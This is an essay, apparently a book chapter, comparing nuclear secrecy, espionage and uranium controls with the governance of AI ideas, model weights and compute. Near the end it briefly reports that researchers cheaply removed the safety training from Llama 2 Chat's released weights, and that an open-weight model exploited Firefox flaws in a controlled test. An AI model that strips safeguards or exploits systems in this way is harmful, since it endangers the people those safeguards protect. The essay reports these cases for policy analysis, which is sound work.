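News of fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard asked Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep quiet about it. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming that the bomb would work. On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, France's leading nuclear physicist, that he might soon send a cable proposing secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published its discovery that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi thought publishing was a scientist's duty, but he accepted a majority vote against it and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

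On 31 March Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers to the journals, which would record the date to protect the physicists' claims to their discoveries but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed, and Niels Bohr went along even though he thought the matter was already public.

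Joliot refused. His team later recalled several reasons. They believed in open science, and they doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. They needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. They expected papers passed around four countries to reach Germany anyway. A press release had also misled them into thinking that an American team had already announced their result.

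On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Grace's study of Szilard, the French paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart describes them more cautiously as official research programmes on nuclear energy, which fits 1939 better.

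Szilard had more success keeping results secret in 1940. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons for graphite to work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard. German physicists later got the measurement wrong, abandoned graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards that element, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then persuaded the journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without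 government involvement.

Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because that project fell behind for other reasons. One unwilling laboratory in Paris could defeat the 1939 attempt at secrecy, whereas Breit's 1940 attempt needed the agreement of only a handful of American editors, and he sought it while German troops were overrunning France. AI researchers post their papers online themselves, so there are no such editors to persuade.

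### Compartments and spies

The Army also divided the work into compartments, so workers learned only what their own jobs required. Most people at Oak Ridge did not know what their plant was making, which could be dangerous. In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that Oak Ridge staff were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. He had to tell the Army that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned why the rules mattered.

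At Los Alamos, Groves's officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that they caught no spies there. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, came to the laboratory with the British mission in 1944 and gave Moscow detailed documents on the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets. Both men had access to secrets because they worked on the bomb. Compartments limit how much one spy can take, but they cannot keep a secret from the people who need it for their work. Fuchs confessed in 1950. Hall had used a different courier, so the testimony that helped convict other spies did not implicate him, and he was never charged.

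Ord writes that in 1944 the head of the Soviet programme, Igor Kurchatov, described a recent batch of stolen documents as about 3,000 pages long, and that a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000. Historians often say that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, and would otherwise not have learned this until August 1945. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the first Soviet bomb, said one or two years "at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Wellerstein doubts that anyone can estimate the time saved, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves.

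The historian David Holloway gives reasons to prefer the lower estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, he explains that the British finding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941 but went unused. The Soviet Union was fighting for its survival, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Kurchatov saw the report only about a year later. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium design, yet it was tested in August 1949, two years behind Kurchatov's original schedule, partly because a reactor had to shut down for a year. Kurchatov estimated that uranium oxide Soviet scientists found in Germany saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, about as much as the lower estimates for spying.

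Stolen knowledge can also mislead. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, and the main one did not work. Soviet physicists pursued it in vain until early 1954, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*.

### Choosing what to publish

Groves knew that his scientists would go home after the war and talk, so he commissioned the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an official history that would settle what they could discuss. Truman personally approved its release, according to *Smyth Report chemical weapon coverup* (2017), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. The history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It even described the publication pact of 1939 and Joliot's refusal.

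The Smyth Report described how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but left out how the bomb crushed its plutonium and other key details. Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, quotes Groves's explanation that it contained everything the government could release without harming national security. Scientists could safely repeat what was in the report but risked prosecution if they revealed more.

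Readers could still deduce more from what Groves had published. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania did so in a series of seminars, turned their notes into a book manuscript in 1946 and ran into legal trouble. Censors also removed a sentence about a problem with reactors between the first printing and the next. Ord recounts that Soviet analysts compared the two versions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important. They had made a similar inference during the war, when well-known American physicists stopped publishing.

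The bombing of Hiroshima had revealed a larger secret, that an atomic bomb was possible. Some scientists argued in the late 1940s that this was the only secret that mattered, but Groves disagreed. In Wellerstein's reconstruction, the generals expected other countries to get the bomb eventually and wanted secrecy to slow them down and raise their costs. By that standard, the spies damaged American secrecy but did not make it worthless.

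### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a civilian commission and created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information on making nuclear weapons and producing fissile material. Other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, until the government declassifies it.

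In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how much protection secrecy gave. The Nth Country Experiment was named for the worry that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, which are heavily redacted. Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. The three had no experience of weapons design and could use only public literature, plus unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions could not give them hints. Their results were Restricted Data, so they needed security clearances to read them.

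They finished their design at the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. An experienced Livermore designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

The result comes from a single team of three physicists who ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and nobody built the device. James Frank, who edited their report, argued that understanding is much harder to transfer than documents, because weapons work relies on practical skills that people learn from one another. The team also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of open research, advantages that wartime Los Alamos lacked. By the 1960s, a determined country could overcome secrecy about the design with perhaps a few years of work by a few good physicists. Access to fissile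 material was a much greater obstacle. The team estimated that a plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff.

The law was challenged in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had put his account together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that his account was still Restricted Data. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication, reasoning that a wrong decision in the magazine's favour could contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed, but in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the article appeared in November, and no appeals court ruled on whether the secrecy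 law was constitutional.

### Ideas, methods and weights

AI developers have three kinds of knowledge to protect, and secrecy works differently for each.

The basic ideas behind today's language models are already public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design these models use, in 2017, and other developers have since published a great deal about training at large scale. Nobody can make this knowledge secret again, just as nobody could with fission after 1939.

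Training methods are more like the engineering knowledge Groves wanted to protect. They include how developers choose data, which experiments failed, and how they keep a long training run stable. Companies have published less about this since 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, data or training method. But methods still spread. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and an account of how it had trained it. OpenAI's announcement had revealed that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima had revealed that the bomb worked. Researchers also take what they know to new employers, often direct competitors, whereas Groves's scientists could not leave for a rival project.

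Weights are different because they are the finished product. After a leak, a rival's lag behind the leader is roughly the time before the leak plus the time the rival needs to turn the secret into something that works, or the time it would have needed without the leak, if that is shorter. For the bomb, turning the secret into a working weapon took years. Ord dates Fuchs's fullest account of the plutonium bomb to October 1945, and the Soviet test came nearly four years later, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and learn to handle plutonium. A thief with a file of weights and enough chips to run it could have a working model within days, because the training is already done.

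The file that holds a model's weights is also small. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second, a thief could send the file out of the building in under 15 minutes. But it is large enough that defenders can slow the theft by limiting outgoing traffic. At a megabyte a second, sending it would take more than 11 days, which gives them time to notice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced limits of this kind in May 2025, but said that its new security standard did not cover states that target the company specifically.

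In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had leaked them online for anyone to download. Hobbyists were soon running a version on laptops, whereas no leaked bomb drawing has ever had a comparable effect.

### How much security weights need

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, is the most detailed study of how to protect model weights from theft. It lists 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery, and defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

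| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
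| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access to them, and paying outsiders to try to steal them. These steps are not enough for the highest level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. This supports Aschenbrenner's third premise, that start-ups cannot protect superintelligence from a great power. But a government can supply guards, intelligence and secure buildings without taking over the research.

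### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the file, through a method called distillation. The rival sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. In 2023 Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to turn a small open-weight model into a passable assistant called Alpaca, for less than $600.

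Early copies made by distillation seemed better than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that the copies picked up the original's confident style, which impressed human raters, but improved little on tasks that their training examples did not cover. Distillation became more powerful once models began to write out their reasoning. DeepSeek trained small models on about 800,000 examples, most of which were reasoning written with the help of its large model. The best of these small models beat one of the same size that had learned by trial and error. OpenAI had cited competition as one reason for hiding its own model's full reasoning from users.

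In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures give some idea of the scale, but they come from Anthropic, which wanted the copying stopped. A company that copies a model this way still needs a strong model of its own to start from, and the copy is best at whatever the questions covered. Distillation therefore helps a close follower more than a newcomer. AI companies also can't easily prevent it altogether, because it relies on the answers they sell.

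### What laboratories have lost

The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains several leaks from AI companies but no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had authorised access, as Fuchs had, and copied more than a thousand files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

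On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot (October 2026), in *OpenAI employee arrested*, reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to its model weights. If the accusation is true, the device was probably meant to record plans and methods, which people discuss aloud.

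In the same month Cathedral, a security start-up, said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. The intrusion did not expose weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and breaking the rules of its reward program for people who report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

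The intrusion suggests that companies guard their weights better than their office software, as RAND would advise. It also suggests that RAND's scale may need revising, because if AI agents can do in hours what used to take skilled people weeks, an attacker with a small budget can attempt what once required a large one. The lack of any known theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since the security officers at Los Alamos knew of no thefts there until years after the war.

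### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Ord concludes from the spying that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of AI development. He estimates that, even with the security of Los Alamos, key AI ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A developer that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would then have almost no lead in which to do the safety work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an online essay, argues that people who worry about AI safety have a reason to oppose spying on any laboratory, because it shrinks the leader's lead and makes rivals more hostile.

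The bomb fits Ord's conclusion only loosely, because the Soviet Union needed four more years to build one despite its excellent spies. His argument applies better to AI when a rival already has the chips to use what it learns. Stolen weights would shorten the delay even more than stolen ideas would. A leak would help a rival less if it were short of chips, much as the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

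Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe raised a different objection in 2021, that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires. The American bomb programme provides examples of both. In 1941 Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the best early thinking about the bomb came from them. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* reports that after the war, Truman and other senior officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know how many bombs the country had.

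Hiding the project from Stalin, who already knew about it, damaged trust. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told him only that America had an unusually destructive weapon. Holloway thinks a plain statement might have made the bomb less damaging to relations between the two countries, although he doubts Stalin would have stopped wanting one. Once a rival has learned a secret, keeping it from the public and from allies does harm and has few benefits.

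In AI, the case for secrecy is much stronger for model weights than for ideas. Protecting weights prevents the most damaging kind of leak and takes little away from public debate, since a company can still publish how the model behaved in safety tests. Restricting ideas would do more harm to outside research and would delay rivals less, because they can often find the same ideas themselves. Methods are harder to judge, because a method for training more capable models may also be what outsiders need to understand to assess whether those models are safe.

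### Could American law make AI knowledge secret from birth?

A rule like Restricted Data would let the government suppress an AI method even if a student worked it out alone. But American courts are hostile to orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Judge Warren said the *Progressive* case was different because Congress had passed a law authorising such orders and because the hydrogen bomb was an exceptional danger. His order is the nearest precedent for an AI rule, but it was a preliminary order from a single trial judge, and the case became moot before a higher court could review it.

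A broad rule for AI would be harder to defend. Restricted Data covers a fairly narrow field that the government had almost to itself in 1946. AI research uses general mathematics and programming, most of it is done outside government, and the same finding may improve a weapon or a medical scan. The government would struggle to show that any one paper threatened immediate disaster, particularly if a foreign laboratory had already published something similar.

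Weights might get less protection from the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model can have a trillion weights, and hardly anyone reads them to learn ideas, so the government could argue that it was regulating a working device rather than speech. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

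Contracts are a safer route for the government. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. Congress could require similar promises from people who work on government AI projects or receive classified information. These promises would cover many of the methods worth protecting, but they would not bind researchers who never signed one, the people secrecy from birth is meant to stop.

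## Controlling the materials: uranium and computer chips

Livermore's physicists designed a plausible bomb in about three person-years, but they could not have built it because they had no plutonium. Other people can copy a bomb design or work it out for themselves, but making kilograms of fissile material requires large plants. Governments have therefore built their controls on nuclear weapons around the material, and many proposals for controlling AI treat advanced computer chips as its nearest equivalent.

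### Why a bomb needs kilograms

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, two or three more neutrons fly out. The chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus. Many escape through the surface of the metal before they can.

The share of neutrons that escapes from a piece of uranium depends on the size of the piece. A sphere with twice the radius has four times the surface but eight times the volume, so a neutron inside it is more likely to hit a nucleus on its way out. In a small piece, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can keep the reaction going.

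The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a related figure, the significant quantity, which is roughly the smallest amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also sets a target for how quickly its inspectors should detect that this much is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|
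| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three if it is still in used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three if it is still in used reactor fuel |
| Natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Some critics say that a skilled designer would need less material than the inspectors' figures assume. But the disagreement is about how many kilograms a bomb needs, and physics sets a minimum. How many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases and how easily another nucleus absorbs one are facts of nature. Eighty years of weapons research have not produced a bomb that needs only a few grams, so inspectors can keep using the same figures for decades.

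Making those kilograms takes heavy industry. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so producing 25 kilograms of it takes more than 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, because enrichment plants can't extract all of it. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a separate plant to extract it from the dangerously radioactive used fuel. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice a country moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges across borders.

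### Groves tries to buy up the world's uranium

Groves hoped to stop rivals even earlier, at the mine. The best ore came from Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. Some of it was about 65 per cent uranium oxide, while North American ore usually contained less than 1 per cent. Edgar Sengier, who ran the Belgian company that owned the mine, had shipped more than 1,000 tonnes of ore to a warehouse on Staten Island in 1940, and the Army bought it in September 1942. Groves then secretly paid geologists to survey uranium deposits around the world.

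In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium outside American and British territory. Thorium is another metal that reactors can turn into fissile material. Groves chaired the Trust. That September Belgium gave the United States and Britain first refusal on the Congo's uranium. By the end of 1945 Groves believed the Trust controlled about 97 per cent of the world's uranium output.

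This encouraged him to forecast a long American monopoly, and in 1945 he thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, had warned the Secretary of War in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, and an American weather plane collected debris from it over the North Pacific a few days later.

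Groves had gained control of the rich ore, but uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and a state willing to spend more could still build a bomb using poor ore. The Soviet Union dug its uranium out of eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia with huge numbers of labourers, many of them forced to work. The Trust may still have delayed Stalin, since his physicists were short of uranium in 1945.

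Later controls focused on the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, which far fewer countries have. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that a country's enrichment capacity largely determines its "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to make enough uranium for one weapon. Inspectors have a good record at the plants they know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a plant under the IAEA's standard safeguards. States that cheated, such as Iraq and Libya, built secret facilities instead.

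### Who makes the chips

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium. Both are slow and expensive, both depend on equipment that few can make, and outsiders can measure the progress of each. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, because it does the processing and isn't used up.

Some researchers argue that compute is easier to regulate than AI's other ingredients. Inspectors can count chips and work out how many operations each performs per second. A chip's owner can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published training method. Advanced chips also depend on several chokepoints, which are essential inputs that few suppliers control.

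Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues cite figures showing that Nvidia in California designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics chips in data centres from 2021 to 2023, but it now has stronger competition. Broadcom helps Google produce its own AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that Broadcom's shipments of these chips, measured by computing power, doubled in a single quarter. TSMC manufactures these chips too.

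By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporting countries have agreed to control. The chip supply chain is therefore narrower than the nuclear one. But it is narrow because a few companies are years ahead in engineering, and competitors can catch up, whereas a plutonium bomb will always need a critical mass of plutonium.

### Finding a data centre

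A single chip is hard to trace because it gives off no radiation and looks much like other electronics. In October, Stewart (2026) reported trade data in *The Epoch Brief* suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Chips are much easier to find once thousands of them are installed together. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a system with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

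Epoch AI used that heat to measure Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, explain the method:

1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building. The type, size and number of units show how much heat a building can shed, and so how much power its computers can use.
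2. They ruled out the northern zone, where near-identical buildings had far fewer cooling towers. AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones.
3. They looked for signs of activity. Coloured "ghosts" around the fans in one image meant that the fans were turning, and vapour hung over a tower in another.
4. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

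They concluded that three buildings were running with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, even though Huawei was not hiding the site and had published useful documents about its servers. A government that wanted to conceal a data centre could put it underground or inside a factory, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

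Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are calculating. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium from a sample, but a regulator needs the owner's records to find out whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Obtaining those records raises problems of privacy and trade secrets.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

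Regulators who want to watch only the largest training runs need a compute threshold. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California uses the same figure in its law on frontier models. Sastry and colleagues calculated in early 2024 that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million, and nobody was then known to have used so much on one model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, the largest runs have now probably passed the threshold.

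The number measures how much calculation went into a model, while the regulator cares about what the model can do. As developers find better methods and better training data, they need less compute to produce a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a threshold *T* must fall after *t* years to

*T* / *r*ᵗ

to cover the same ability. If compute needs fall threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations has to drop to 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years.

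The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and only the main stage of their training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages, and found that the compute needed had fallen between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, revised his figure in Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*. His best guess for all training was about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lay between 2 and 50. At a tenfold rate, the threshold has to drop to 10²³ after three years.

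| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after three years | H100 chips needed to train for a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 130,000 |
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 |
| 3-fold (2024 study) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4,800 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess, 2026) | 10²³ | 130 |
| 60-fold (highest MIRI estimate) | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1, for about 18 days |

The last column assumes that the chips run at 30 per cent of their peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues do in their estimate. After three years at the threefold rate, the training run would still need a large data centre. At the tenfold rate, it would fit in a room, and satellite images would not help find it.

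The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several narrower measurements of about threefold, for language models and image recognition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, based on the cost of running open-weight models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The MIRI figure covers catching up by any means, which can include training on a stronger model's answers. This makes it more relevant to a regulator, since an ability is just as dangerous if a developer reached it by copying. But the figure is based on few models and on test scores, which developers can raise without making a model equally good at real work.

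Some improvements may also help large developers more than small ones. In experiments Ho describes, the transformer cut the compute needed, compared with an older design, about 6-fold in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, someone with 130 chips cannot count on the full savings the table assumes. Ho found the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because the experiments were tiny by current standards.

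Lowering the threshold extends the rules to many people whom nobody meant to regulate. At the 2024 prices that Sastry and colleagues used, 10²³ operations would cost about $100,000, which a university department or a small company could afford. Google DeepMind used fewer operations than that to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Baker suggests updating thresholds as methods improve. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

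Centrifuges also made uranium enrichment fifty times more efficient, so secret plants became smaller and easier to hide. But that gain took decades, and a bomb still needed as much uranium as before. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, AI developers cut the compute they need fiftyfold in about 20 months, and compute is what the threshold measures.

### The frontier and the fixed level

The compute needed for any given ability is falling, but the most advanced models are using more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about fivefold a year. If that continues, a frontier model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will have a successor in three years that takes more than 10²⁸. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers reached the frontier mainly by using more compute, while the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor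 of up to 8,000 over the period it covered.

Chip controls can therefore affect who leads much more than who eventually gets a particular ability. This makes them useful if the danger comes from one side being ahead, as in Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of a few months could settle a war, but less useful if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as when a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues accept this, describing chip controls as a way to influence when people get an ability rather than whether they do. They want governments to use the time gained to build defences, with the help of the stronger models that only large developers will have.

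### China's smaller supply of compute

China is the main test of what a chip shortage can achieve. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year to Nvidia's roughly 6 million, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, mostly because American export controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China and Chinese replacements are unlikely before then.

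Huawei also has far less than Nvidia of the fast memory that keeps AI chips supplied with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories increase production.

Horinger shows the same gap at a single site. It has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page that tracks the site building by building, projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still well short of what Colossus 2 has now.

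Horinger has only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's compute, but that is enough to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that American regulators chose in 2023. If all of its chips worked on one training run at 30 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform that many operations in about seven weeks, whereas Colossus 2 would take three to four days. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's count widens the seven weeks to between four and fifteen, and Huawei's chips may be harder to use efficiently than Nvidia's. China's shortage of compute does, however, keep its companies from running as many experiments, training the very largest models and serving as many users.

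Huawei is also making up for poor quality with quantity, as Soviet miners did with ore. Nvidia wires 72 chips together in one rack so tightly that they work almost as a single machine. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 weaker chips and accepts slower links between those that are far apart. This uses more power, but China has plenty.

It is harder to establish how well Chinese chips work for training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyzes leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei hardware. It also discusses a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can already support very large training runs, though not on the scale of Colossus 2.

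### Chips last, and most do harmless work

Every bomb needs its own plutonium, but a chip can be reused for one training run after another. Limiting chip sales therefore limits how fast a developer can work, and chips already sold stay in use until they wear out or become too slow to be useful. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

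Nuclear material also has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, which cannot make a bomb unless someone enriches it further. A country can have nuclear electricity and agree not to own the plants that could enrich uranium for a bomb. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

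Sastry and colleagues propose regulating only large concentrations of computing power instead. Chips built for AI data centres are a tiny share of all chips, and only large companies can afford enough of them to train a frontier model, so a regulator could leave everyone else alone. This protects privacy and small businesses. But Sastry and colleagues admit that as training becomes cheaper, models with dangerous abilities will be trainable below the size limit. A size limit also cannot separate good uses from bad ones within a large data centre. Most AI chips spend most of their time running finished models for customers, and many of them could be switched to training without any change visible by satellite.

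### Copies of a finished model

All of this concerns people who want to train a model themselves. Someone who can download the weights doesn't need to train one, which Sastry and colleagues see as a serious weakness in the comparison with uranium. In early 2024 they thought a few dozen chips might be enough to run one copy of a frontier model.

Running a model is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. A developer also can't rely on the safety training it gave the model. After Meta published the weights of Llama 2 Chat, researchers removed most of its safety training with one graphics chip and $200.

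In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models, but they are good enough to do damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security fixes that had not yet reached users and found ways to exploit the flaws those fixes repaired.

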